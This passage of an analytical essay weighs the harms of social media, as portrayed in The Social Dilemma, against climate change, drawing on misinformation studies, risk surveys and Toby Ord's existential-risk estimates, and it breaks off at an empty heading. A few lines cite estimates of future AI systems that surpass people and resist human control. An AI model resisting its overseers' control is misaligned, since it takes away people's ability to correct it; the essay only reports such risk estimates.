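Climate research shares this weakness with research on social media, because whether a heatwave leads to a war, or a hostile feed leads to a failed state, depends on how people and governments behave under pressures they have never faced. The climate hazard itself is much better understood. Physicists have known for more than a century that carbon dioxide traps heat, thermometer records go back to the 1850s, and air bubbles in Antarctic ice record the atmosphere of the past 800,000 years. Anyone can check these data. Social media has existed for about two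 decades, and the companies that run it hold most of the records.

Ord's allowance for the unknown could also apply to social media, because it is new for billions of people to get their news from software that competes for their attention. But the two allowances need not be the same size. We know from physics that continued emissions could take the planet well outside the conditions in which every human civilisation has lived, and nobody has yet measured a change on that scale from social media.

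## Evidence that social media holds back climate action

Lanier predicts in the film that humanity will probably fail to deal with climate change if the status quo continues for another 20 years. If he is right, some future warming counts as a harm done by social media. But falsehoods can delay emissions cuts only if people see them, believe them and then act or vote differently, and only if governments would otherwise have done more. There is less evidence for each of these steps than for the one before.

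### Orlowski's audiences and Google's suggestions

At the Mizuho event, Orlowski blamed "an alternate reality" sold to people every day for the climate denial he met while showing his earlier films. But he could not know where these people got their beliefs, and national surveys do not show that denial grew as social media spread. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities found that in 2008, 71% of Americans thought global warming was happening. The figure fell to 57% in early 2010 but has been about 70% again in recent years. The gap in belief between Democrats and Republicans did widen, but the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found that it was already growing in the early 2000s.

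Orlowski also repeated Rosenstein's claim that Google completes "climate change is" differently for different people. The claim is plausible, because Google says its suggestions depend partly on a person's location and past searches. But the specific example remains unverified, because Rosenstein names no cities in the transcript on Scraps from the Loft, and neither he nor Orlowski says when anyone ran the searches or how many they ran. A proper test would run the same search from many places at the same time, signed out, and repeat it often enough to separate real differences between places from random variation.

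Even if the test confirmed the claim, it would be weak evidence about social media. Google's suggestions come largely from what other people type, so "hoax" may appear in a city simply because many people there already suspect a hoax or want to check whether there is one. Search suggestions also differ from social media feeds, which are ranked for engagement.

### A review of 300 studies

The broadest survey of climate misinformation is *Information Integrity about Climate Science* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Zurich-based organisation of researchers. Its reviewers found 2,276 publications, narrowed them down by relevance, date, language and citation count, and added some from law and computer science to reach 300.

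A review of research on climate misinformation concluded that misleading information is obstructing and delaying the response to climate change. Much of it comes from fossil fuel companies, governments and political parties, and its focus has shifted from denial that the planet is warming towards doubt that the solutions will work. Social media helps to spread it. During the 2020 American election, for example, fossil fuel companies and their allies used Facebook more than any other platform for targeted advertising. Traditional media remain important too. One study in the review found that people who dispute climate science were almost as visible in mainstream media as climate scientists.

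The IPIE reviewers are more cautious about effects. They write that the effects of media on attitudes and behaviour are "rarely direct or strong" and depend on what people already believe. But the announcement of the review, reposted in beSpacific's *New IPIE Report*, called misinformation "the greatest barrier to climate action". The review can't support that claim. The reviewers searched for words such as "misinformation", "denial" and "greenwashing", so they collected studies of misleading information and nothing comparable on the cost of clean energy or rivalry between states. They also did not calculate an average effect. Seventy of the 300 publications focus on the United States, and only one focuses on Africa.

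### What happens when people read climate falsehoods

Experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. In the largest, published in 2024, Tobia Spampatti and colleagues recruited 6,816 people in 12 countries and showed everyone except a control group real examples of climate disinformation. The disinformation lowered belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. It made people's feelings about climate action more negative by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move them to about the 37th. Six attempts to prepare people in advance, such as telling them how strongly scientists agree, gave almost no protection.

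These effects are bigger than most of the feed experiments found, but the participants read a concentrated dose and answered questions straight afterwards. Someone scrolling through Facebook might see one such post among hundreds. Still, the result suggests that attacks on climate policy could do more damage than outright denial, which makes the shift IPIE describes more worrying.

Other experiments had mixed results. In one that IPIE describes, messages in favour of climate action barely changed people's views, but denial messages reduced belief in human-caused warming. In another, false experts had little or no effect. A third study found that exposure to fake climate news mattered less to people's beliefs than their politics and background did.

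Few experiments follow people for long, but Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2022) surveyed Americans four times, with 2,898 completing the final round. Articles about climate science made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, but both effects faded, and sceptical opinion pieces could weaken them. A steady supply of sceptical content might therefore cancel out what people learn from good reporting, even if no single article matters much.

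### Climate content on the platforms

The harm also depends on how many people see these posts, and the audits are poor evidence of that. In 2019 Joachim Allgaier studied 200 YouTube videos. He found them by searching for ten climate-related terms, using software that hid his identity so that YouTube could not personalise the results. Of these videos, 107 contradicted the scientific consensus. But 91 of those were about conspiracy theories such as "chemtrails", the belief that aircraft secretly spray chemicals, and some of his search terms, such as "climate manipulation", would tend to return such videos.

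In January 2020, the campaign group Avaaz examined the 100 videos that YouTube most often suggested alongside results for "global warming" and found that 16% contained misinformation. For "climate change", the figure was 8%. YouTube was therefore recommending misinformation to people who had searched for a neutral phrase. Avaaz had no baseline, so its figures do not show amplification, and YouTube has changed since. In the 2026 audit of polarising topics, which included climate change, TikTok steered test accounts towards safe subjects instead.

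There is better evidence that online discussion of the climate has become more divided. Max Falkenberg and colleagues (2022) studied Twitter posts about the UN's annual climate summits from 2014 to 2021. Polarisation was low until the 2019 summit and then rose sharply at the next one, COP26 in Glasgow, mainly because right-wing accounts had become more active. Their activity relative to pro-climate accounts was four times what it had been in 2015. Accusations of hypocrisy, such as that leaders flew to a climate summit in private jets, appealed to both sides. However, the study measured who was posting, and a small group can post much more without persuading anyone.

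A loud minority could still do harm by making itself look like a majority. IPIE cites research in which readers were more likely to agree with a sceptical blog post when other readers had endorsed it. This effect may help explain why people underestimate others' support for climate action. In a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) found that 69% would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. Politicians who make the same mistake might avoid policies that most voters would accept. Newspapers that give sceptics equal space could also create this impression, and the survey cannot separate their effect from that of social media.

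### The COP30 declaration

Governments have started to treat climate misinformation as a problem in its own right. At the COP30 summit in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, a group of them launched the Declaration on Information Integrity on Climate Change, which calls threats to reliable information "one of the defining challenges of our time".

According to the French Foreign Ministry's *COP30*, the declaration asks governments to pass laws that protect reliable climate information while respecting human rights. It also asks them to protect journalists and researchers, pay for research on disinformation and make platforms aware of their responsibilities. That last request would not by itself make any company change how it ranks content. UNRIC's *COP30*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, adds that Brazil put an initial $1 million into a fund for this work, and that the fund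 soon received 447 proposals from almost 100 countries.

UNRIC lists 13 early signatories: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Uruguay. EnviroNews Nigeria counts 17 founding signatories and three that joined later. By 18 November 2026 there were 29, including Colombia, according to *COP31 : les États s'engagent contre la désinformation climatique* (Fabre, 2026), a report by the French campaign group QuotaClimat. UNRIC's early list does not include China, the United States, India or Russia, the four countries that emit the most carbon dioxide.

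Follow-up has been modest. Global Issues' *COP31* (2026) reports that at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the declaration's backers published guidance for AI companies and a charter for advertisers meant to stop advertising money from funding climate denial. The *Plan to Accelerate the Promotion of Information Integrity on Climate Change*, hosted by the UN's climate body, the UNFCCC, rates its own expected impact on 2030 targets as "Medium".

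The negotiations at Antalya also showed how states can obstruct climate action without social media. Fabre reports that Saudi Arabia objected to the phrase "best available science", which is in the Paris Agreement, and told the meeting that science can sometimes be biased. The Arab Group of countries blocked any mention of misinformation in the talks on climate research. At preparatory talks in June, countries had already complained of attacks on the science by a "small group of fossil fuels interests", according to Digital Journal's *Nations allege 'attacks' on science at key climate talks* (2026). These diplomats were defending their countries' oil revenues, and improving Facebook probably would not have changed their minds.

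### Failure before Facebook, and progress since

Organised denial is older than social media. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies helped set up the Global Climate Coalition to oppose cuts in emissions. IPIE describes how American electricity companies spread doubt about climate change in the 1990s, and how ExxonMobil paid for opinion-style advertisements in the *New York Times*. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Countries agreed on the Kyoto Protocol later that year, but the United States never ratified it. Between 1990 and 2004, the year Facebook began, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about a quarter.

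Climate progress has sped up as social media has spread, which suggests that social media is not the decisive obstacle. Fossil fuel emissions grew by about 3% a year in the 2000s but by less than 1% a year in the past decade. Electricity from a new solar farm cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Electric cars rose from about 4% of new car sales in 2020 to more than 20% in 2024. Cheap technology also spreads among people who disagree about the science. Texas, which Republicans have governed for decades, produces more wind power than any other US state.

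This comparison can't rule out that emissions would have fallen by now without social media. Much of the slowdown also came from changes in the economy of China, where the government blocks Facebook, X and YouTube. But the comparison does show that the world can make faster progress while using these platforms heavily than it did before they existed.

Public opinion has not turned against climate action either. In the 125-country survey, 89% of people wanted their government to do more. Climate campaigners have also used the platforms successfully. Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, and photographs of it spread on Instagram and Twitter. By September 2019, organisers counted millions of people at strikes around the world. IPIE notes that online reactions to Thunberg were both positive and negative, so the same posts that recruited supporters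 probably also provoked opponents. Nobody has worked out whether the platforms have helped or hindered climate policy overall.

### Cost, lobbying and rivalry between states

Many people who say they want climate action oppose particular policies when they learn what those policies would cost them. In 2018 a planned rise in French fuel taxes set off the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) protests, which organisers coordinated through Facebook groups and videos. The government cancelled the rise that December. Facebook made the protests easier to organise, but many protesters had a real grievance because they could not manage without a car where they lived.

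Misinformation and concerns about cost can also reinforce each other. *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), based on a French survey, found that most people would reject a carbon tax even if the government distributed all the revenue equally. They overestimated how much they would lose, and opponents tended to dismiss information showing that they would gain. Correcting such beliefs could increase support considerably, so false claims about costs may well delay policy. The study did not establish whether these beliefs came from social media.

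Lobbying is one of the few obstacles to climate action whose effect researchers have tried to measure. In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have limited the country's emissions, but the bill did not pass the Senate. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated that lobbying had cut its chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, because companies that expected to lose from it lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. There is no comparable estimate for social media. Lobbyists can also appeal directly to a few hundred legislators without having to persuade the public.

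Rivalry between states would delay action even if everyone were perfectly informed. Suppose a country suffers 5% of the world's climate damage, and that cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs it $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide:

benefit to the country = 5% × $200 = $10

The world gains $150 from the cut, but the country loses $40. A government that cares only about its own citizens will wait for others to act, and so will its rivals. Treaties exist to solve this problem, and the Senate objected in 1997 partly because some other countries would not have to cut emissions. Social media could make treaties harder to agree on by encouraging nationalism, but governments would have an incentive to wait even without it.

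### How many years of delay?

We can convert delay into warming with two figures from UNEP's estimates and current emissions. Every 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.1°C, and people emit about 40 billion tonnes a year. If emissions stay at today's level for some extra years before they start to fall along the same path:

extra warming = years of delay × 40 / 200 × 0.1°C = years of delay × 0.02°C

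A five-year delay would therefore add 0.1°C of warming, and a 20-year delay would add 0.4°C. An extra 0.4°C would be a serious harm on top of the 2.8°C that current policies imply, but the evidence is far from showing that social media has caused a delay that long.

Small effects on opinion could most plausibly cause a large delay by deciding a close election. In 2024, fewer than one voter in 100 in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin would have had to switch to Trump's opponent for him to lose. In 2025 UNEP estimated that his withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel out about 0.1°C of progress. If social media decided that election, it could be responsible for as much warming as a five-year delay would cause.

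It is very uncertain whether social media decided the election. The experiment on X's algorithm found that the algorithm moved some people's political opinions to the right, so such an effect is possible. But the trial that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election did not find a statistically significant effect on support for Trump. In an election this close, inflation, the choice of candidate and many other things could each have decided the result.

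This evidence is compatible with a delay of up to a few years, or with no net delay if the platforms have helped climate movements as much as their opponents. Lanier may still be right that humanity will fail on climate change by 2040, since warming is already on course to pass 1.5°C. But cost, lobbying and rivalry between states could cause such a failure without social media, as they did in the 1990s.

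## Expert and public rankings of global threats

Researchers who study human extinction usually list climate change, but not social media, among the threats. In surveys, officials, business leaders and the public often rank false information above climate change. Because some rankings support each side of the comparison, it matters who made each one and what question they were answering.

### Lists made by existential-risk researchers

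The best-known list is a table in Ord's *The Precipice* of his best guesses at the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He put unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's) at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. His total for all hazards was 1 in 6. He warned that any of these numbers could easily be three times too high or too low.

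Ord's table has no entry for social media, but a permanent dystopia built on it would fall under either other human-made risks, which he put at 1 in 50, or unforeseen ones, which he put at 1 in 30. Both figures are far higher than his figure for climate change, though he did not attribute any part of them to social media.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked many more people. According to Hadshar, who helped the institute write up the results, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster put the chances at 9% and 1%. A catastrophe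 meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

The tournament's questions about particular threats covered nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI, so it produced no figure for extinction through climate change or social media. But the total risk of extinction includes every cause, so a superforecaster who put it at 1% was giving climate change, social media and everything else combined at most a 1% chance of causing extinction. The institute's follow-up project in 2023 covered only AI.

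In 2022 the US Congress passed a law that listed catastrophic threats for federal agencies to assess, and RAND, an American research organisation, did the work. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. Congress had asked more broadly about emerging technologies, but RAND concentrated on AI. The absence of social media therefore reflects what legislators had in mind in 2022 rather than a finding by RAND that it is harmless.

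*The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (Jehn et al., 2025) sorted more than 3,000 publications that mention global catastrophic or existential risk into ten groups, based on the works they cite in common. Some groups matched familiar threats such as climate change, pandemics and AI, but none centred on social media. Most of the research came from the United States and Britain, and a small number of people had written many of the papers, so a few researchers' interests can decide what the field covers.

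In 2020 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, several of them at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote about the film's subject under the name "epistemic security", which is roughly a society's ability to get reliable information and act on it. They worried that a society without it would respond badly to a crisis such as a pandemic. Like Harris, they treat bad information as a risk factor.

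### Surveys of officials and experts

False information ranks much higher in surveys that ask broader questions. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* surveyed more than 1,300 people from business, universities, governments, international bodies and civil society in August and September 2025. Respondents scored the "likely impact" of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. The table shows the rankings of the risks closest to the film's subject, those closest to climate change, and two others for comparison.

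| Risk | Over two years | Over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Societal polarisation | 3rd | 9th |
| Online harms | 12th | 18th |
| Extreme weather events | 4th | 1st |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24th | 3rd |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26th | 2nd |
| Infectious diseases | 27th | 22nd |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th |

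The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks misinformation above extreme weather over two years but below it over ten. Climate change is not listed separately because the Forum classes it as a "structural force" that influences other risks, so respondents could express concern about it only through entries such as extreme weather. Asked to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 8% of respondents chose extreme weather, 7% misinformation and fewer than 1% online harms.

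Business leaders are less worried about the environment. The Forum separately asked more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies about the biggest risks to their own countries over the next two years. In the country tables of the *Global Risks Report 2026*, American executives ranked misinformation third, behind an economic downturn and declining health, and listed no environmental risk in their top five.

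Climate change ranked above misinformation in the United Nations' first Global Risk Report (2024), which is based on 1,111 survey responses from 136 countries. Respondents rated 28 risks on how likely each was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and how severe the harm would be, and the UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. "Climate change inaction" came first with 37.2, and misinformation and disinformation came third with 35.4, just behind large-scale pollution. The top three scores are close together compared with the full range, as the lowest-ranked risk, an event in space such as a solar flare, scored 23.4.

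Misinformation's ranking also varied by region. It came second in Europe and North America, which supplied 46% of the responses, but was outside the top ten in North Africa and Western Asia. Respondents everywhere thought international institutions were better prepared for climate inaction than for any other risk, and put misinformation among the five risks those institutions were least prepared for. Someone deciding where extra effort would help most might therefore reasonably choose misinformation, even if they believe climate change will do more harm.

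For the second edition, published in September 2026, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries. Respondents still rated climate inaction the most important of the 28 risks, although they rated environmental risks as a group slightly lower than before.

### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Manhattan Project scientists helped to found, has published its Doomsday Clock since 1947. The closer the hands are to midnight, the closer the magazine's board of experts thinks humanity is to a global catastrophe of its own making. In January 2026 the board moved the hands forward four seconds to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). The setting is a collective judgement and can't be converted into a probability.

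The board's reasons are more useful than the number. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists climate change as a danger in its own right, alongside nuclear war, biological threats and AI, but describes false information as undermining the public discussion needed to deal with those dangers. The board's longer statement on technology, the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies*, criticises social media platforms for retreating from their promises to moderate content and calls for better governance of them.

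The board therefore treats false information as a risk factor too, but doesn't measure how large the effect is. At the announcement, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, put it more strongly, calling the state of public information "the crisis beneath all crises", almost the same phrase the film's website uses for social media. But she was describing an obstacle to dealing with nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, so her remark doesn't rank social media above them as a cause of extinction.

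### What the public thinks

People see false information online as a slightly greater threat than climate change, according to the latest large international poll to ask about both. *International Opinion on Global Threats* (Poushter, Fagan et al., 2025) reports surveys of almost 32,000 adults in 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. People said whether each of five issues was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country. In the median country, 72% called the spread of false information online a major threat and 67% said the same of climate change. False information was the top concern in seven countries, including Germany, Britain and the United States, while climate change was top in none.

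In the United States, the difference comes mostly from conservatives. Among liberals, 84% see climate change as a major threat and 82% see false information as one. Among conservatives, the figures are 20% and 60%. People who agree that false information is a major threat can still disagree completely about which information is false, and each side may be thinking of the other's favourite news sources. The apparent consensus might disappear if the question were about a particular platform or policy.

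A newer poll has a similar result for disinformation. In a survey published in November, 77% of people across 30 countries saw the deliberate spread of false information as a real threat, ahead of hacking, terrorism and armed conflict (Ipsos, 2026). Wars kill far more people than hackers do, so respondents may be thinking less about deaths than about what they are likely to come across themselves.

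The next table puts the lists side by side.

| List | Who judged | What they judged | Period | Climate change | Social media or false information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | One philosopher | Chance of existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | No entry |
| Forecasting tournament | 169 forecasters | Chance of catastrophe or extinction | To 2100 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
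| RAND | Research team | Six catastrophic hazards | Mainly the next decade | Included | Not included |
| World Economic Forum | About 1,100 people who scored severity | Likely impact, from 1 to 7 | 2 and 10 years | Extreme weather 4th, then 1st | Misinformation 2nd, then 4th |
| United Nations | 1,111 officials, experts and others | Likelihood and severity | To 2050 | Inaction 1st | Misinformation 3rd |
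| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Board of experts | Closeness to global catastrophe | Not stated | A main threat | Makes other threats harder to handle |
| Poushter and colleagues | Adults in 25 countries | Major threat to own country | Present | 67% | 72% |

### Why the lists disagree

Imagine a flood that is certain to kill 100,000 people within two years, and an asteroid with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone by 2100. Anyone ranking the two by urgency or likelihood would put the flood first. Anyone ranking them by the chance of extinction would put the asteroid first, and so would anyone asking how bad each would be if it happened. The average number of deaths also favours the asteroid:

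8 billion × 1/10,000 = 800,000

None of these people has made a mistake. They have answered different questions, as the makers of the threat lists have.

In the UN's 2026 survey, climate inaction ranked first in importance, but the UN News story carried by allAfrica, *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), led with war. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) explains that war had risen 16 places in imminence, a separate measure of how soon people expect a risk to do serious harm. About 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war within a year. In the 2024 survey, misinformation led on a similar question, with 84% saying it was already doing significant harm to a large part of humanity, compared with 70% for climate inaction. A threat can rank first in urgency because its effects have started, even if those effects are far from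 fatal to civilisation.

The World Economic Forum's ranking is an even poorer measure of extinction risk. Over a ten-year horizon, its respondents ranked biological, chemical and nuclear weapons 20th and infectious diseases 22nd, below debt and pollution. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and the risk from pollution far lower. The Forum's respondents may still agree with him, because the Forum defines a global risk as something that would harm a significant share of the world's output, population or natural resources, which a long recession could do.

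The scale also leaves little room to separate very different outcomes, since someone who gives a severe recession a 6 out of 7 can give human extinction only one point more. And "likely impact" could mean the harm a risk would do if it happened, or that harm weighted by its probability. The Forum averages all the scores together, even though a respondent who reads it the first way should score nuclear war near 7, while one who reads it the second way might choose 3.

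"Misinformation" is also a much wider category than the film's. The UN defines it as false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means harm. That includes a state broadcaster's lies, a rumour in a private message, a politician's misleading speech and a fake video. These would all exist without engagement-based ranking, though some would reach fewer people. The category is also too narrow, because it excludes accurate posts that make people hate each other or refuse a vaccine. The Forum's entry for online harms seems closer to social media, and it ranked ten places below misinformation in the two-year outlook and 14 places below it in the ten-year outlook.

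The climate entries don't match climate change exactly either. Extreme weather includes storms that would have happened without climate change. The UN's entry is for inaction on climate change, which it defines as a failure by people, governments or organisations to take substantial measures. If false information prevents such measures, it helps cause the risk ranked above it. The UN's first- and third-ranked risks therefore overlap, and the gap between them cannot show which problem would be worse on its own.

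### How much weight the judgements deserve

Judgements like these can be useful evidence when people know the subject and quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. These rankings meet neither condition well. The World Economic Forum's respondents include business leaders, officials and academics, who are asked about everything from inflation to ecosystem collapse. Nobody is an expert on all 33 risks, so most of the scores come from people judging risks outside their field.

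Opinions about threats also change faster than the threats themselves. Poushter and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who called climate change a major threat fell by 11 points in Greece, Italy and the Netherlands. In nine rich countries, the share worried about infectious diseases dropped from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. New information might justify part of these changes, but much of the change probably reflects what was in the news. In the Forum's two-year ranking, extreme weather likewise dropped from second to fourth in a single year as respondents became more worried about trade and sanctions.

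The forecasters in the tournament had more reason to be careful, since the institute rewarded accuracy. It could not check predictions about 2100, so for those questions it rewarded participants for accurately predicting one another's answers. This gave forecasters a reason to understand one another's arguments, but a whole group can agree and be wrong. In 2025 the institute scored the short-term questions whose answers were known by then. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Accuracy on those questions did not show whether the more worried or the less worried participants were right about extinction.

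The two groups also disagreed about the chance of extinction, estimating 6% and 1% after months of debate with access to the same arguments. If well-informed people can differ by a factor of six on the total risk, their estimates for a single cause are unlikely to be precise. Ord's and Halstead's estimates for climate change are even further apart.

Such estimates are still somewhat informative, because the people who made them had to consider how each hazard could kill everyone or prevent recovery. Ord did this for climate change, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for social media. This is partly because the field is small and has other interests, and partly because social media could cause extinction only through something else, such as a nuclear war, that is already listed separately. The expert lists therefore modestly support the view that climate change is the greater direct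 risk. The surveys that rank misinformation higher provide almost no evidence against that view, since their questions were not about extinction.

The rankings are better evidence about politics. The UN justifies its survey by saying that perceptions influence what governments and institutions do. If 72% of people in a typical country think false information is a major threat, a government may find public support for regulating platforms, but it could just as easily use the figure as an excuse for censorship.

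### Harris turns to AI

Harris has reordered his warnings since the film. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he and Raskin gave a talk in San Francisco called *The A.I. Dilemma*. They described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, because recommender systems learn from data what will hold each person's attention, and said humanity had lost. They called systems that produce text, images and code the second contact. In both cases, they argued, companies race to release products before anyone knows how to make them safe, and any company that slows down alone risks falling behind.

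In a TED talk in April 2025, Harris said that people had once discussed what social media could do while ignoring what its incentives made likely, and he warned against repeating the mistake with AI. He made the same argument about incentives in *The Social Dilemma*, but he now uses social media mainly as a precedent for AI, which he considers a larger danger.

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate concerns future AI systems that could surpass people in most abilities and resist attempts to control them. A recommender system that chooses videos can do neither, so the estimate does not cover social media, even if social media is an early case of AI. Harris compares how companies behave, and two industries can compete in the same reckless way even if one sells a far more dangerous product.

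Harris also had a probability to quote for AI. The San Francisco talk opened with the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humanity will go extinct because it fails to control AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that this came from a survey question that only 162 people had answered. But in a later survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Harris never had such a figure for social media, and nobody has asked researchers the same question about feeds.

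Critics see Harris's warnings about AI as a repeat of his alarm about social media. The historian Lee Vinsel had already used *The Social Dilemma* in 2021 as an example of what he calls "criti-hype", in which critics accept a company's boasts about the power of its product and turn them into warnings. Advertisers want to hear that a platform can change what people think, and the film makes the same claim. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, has accused Harris of bringing the same methods to AI and described the result as a business built on panic.

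Vinsel's criticism fits the experiments on feeds, which mostly found effects much smaller than the film implies. That is a good reason to check Harris's claims about AI carefully, but it can't show they are false. Many AI researchers with no connection to the film share his concern because of what more capable systems might do, not because of what happened on Facebook.

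## Comparing a direct threat with a condition that worsens other threats

The expert lists include no separate probability for social media, but Harris's argument doesn't require one. He claims that people who can't agree on facts can't solve any serious problem, so damage to shared knowledge makes pandemics, wars and warming more dangerous. In an interview hosted by Goldman Sachs, he said that our ability to work on the climate depends on our ability to "see the same reality". If he is right, the combined increase in risk could be greater than the whole risk from climate change.

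*The Dilemma*, a page on the film's website, goes further, claiming that without repairing the information ecosystem, "we'll never be able to address the challenges that plague humanity". Taken literally, that is wrong, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox even though they spread propaganda against each other throughout the Cold War. But the weaker claim that disagreement could make failure more likely is plausible enough to deserve a calculation.

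### Epistemic security

Seger and colleagues describe how the damage might happen in *Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies*, published by the Alan Turing Institute five weeks after the film reached Netflix. They define epistemic security in terms of protecting how a society produces, distributes, acquires and assesses information, and they think new technology has made this harder. Hostile or careless people can interfere more easily, essential warnings get lost among other information, closed groups reject whatever challenges them, and readers struggle to tell which sources to trust. Engagement-based ranking could worsen all of these problems, but it isn't the only cause of any of them.

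Seger, in *Exploring epistemic security*, asks readers to imagine a text message warning of a nuclear strike on the nearest big city. After months of seeing fake accounts and doubtful videos, they might assume the message is fake too. Distrust can also make people react to a danger that isn't there. In 2017, an argument between two men on a London Underground platform set off a stampede at Oxford Circus, as false reports of gunshots spread on Twitter. Yet Seger thinks the world is more epistemically secure than ever in one respect, because good information has never been easier to make available.

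Seger (2023) later proposed, in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising. If a new weapon gave governments an hour to respond instead of a week, for example, they would have less time to sort true reports from false ones. A society could then become less safe even if its citizens were as well informed as before. This argument is consistent with the experiments that found little effect from changing feeds, but it also makes social media less central, because the same gap between the security a society has and the security it needs would open without social media.

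In *Stewardship of global collective behavior*, Bak-Coleman, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) argued that the study of how large groups behave should become a "crisis discipline", a field that, like conservation biology, has to give advice before it fully understands its subject. They argued that nobody, including the people who build the platforms, knows much about how design decisions affect collective behaviour. In the University of Washington's *Communication technology study of collective behavior must be crisis discipline researchers argue* (2021), Bak-Coleman said that societies might have about ten years to deal with the climate, but "far less time to sort out our social systems".

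That is the closest any of these researchers comes to the ranking some viewers took from the film. But Bak-Coleman was ranking deadlines, not the harm from missing them. His deadline also depends on the assumption that societies must fix their information problems before they can cut emissions, and emissions growth has slowed without such a fix.

### Ord's test for a risk factor

Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to use evidence to do the most good, discussed the film online in 2020. One sceptic, who hadn't seen it, wrote that its harms sounded terrible but didn't amount to existential catastrophe, and asked whether it showed any concrete mechanism. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who works on recommender systems, answered with Ord's idea of a risk factor. He argued that recommender systems distract billions of people from the most pressing problems, and that the world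 would be less likely to contain a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 if everyone were following political scandals.

Ord explained how to measure a risk factor in his podcast interview with Wiblin and colleagues. Imagine pressing a button that removes the factor, then ask how far total existential risk over the next century would fall. If the total is R, and removing the factor would cut it by a share g, then:

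contribution of the factor = g × R

A condition that worsens other threats can pose a much greater risk than a direct threat. Ord guessed that removing the possibility of war between great powers would cut his 1 in 6 estimate of total existential risk by about a tenth. That possibility therefore contributes about 1 in 60, nearly 17 times his figure for the direct risk from climate change.

Social media and climate change can both contribute to the same catastrophe. Suppose feeds delay climate action, the added warming causes a famine, and the famine starts a nuclear war that ends civilisation. Removing either the feeds or the warming would have prevented the war, so it counts fully toward the risk from each. We can still compare the two by estimating how much the total risk would fall if each were removed alone, but we can't divide that total between them.

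Ord put the direct existential risk from climate change at 0.1%. To match it, social media would need:

g = 0.1% / 16.7% = 0.6%

The threshold is this low only if social media worsens every threat in the same proportion. The next table uses Ord's 2020 estimates to show how the threshold rises if social media worsens only some of them.

| Threats that social media worsens | Their combined risk | Cut in that risk needed to equal 0.1% |
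| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 16.7% | 0.6% |
| Unaligned AI and engineered pandemics | 13.3% | 0.75% |
| Engineered pandemics only | 3.3% | 3% |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 0.3% | 33% |

If feeds affect only the threats in the last row, fixing them would have to prevent a third of all existential catastrophes from war and environmental damage. Neither the trials nor the history of climate policy suggests an effect that large. If feeds also affect the risks from AI and pandemics, a change too small for anyone to notice would be enough.

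The share of total risk that social media would have to account for also depends on whose estimates we use. If total risk is 1%, the median superforecaster's figure for extinction, social media would have to account for a tenth of it to match a climate risk of 0.1%. If we keep Ord's total but use Halstead's 1 in 100,000 for climate change, the required share drops to 0.006%. With a share that small, almost any social problem would outrank the direct risk from climate change, mainly because the direct risk is so low.

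### Does public disagreement affect pandemics and AI?

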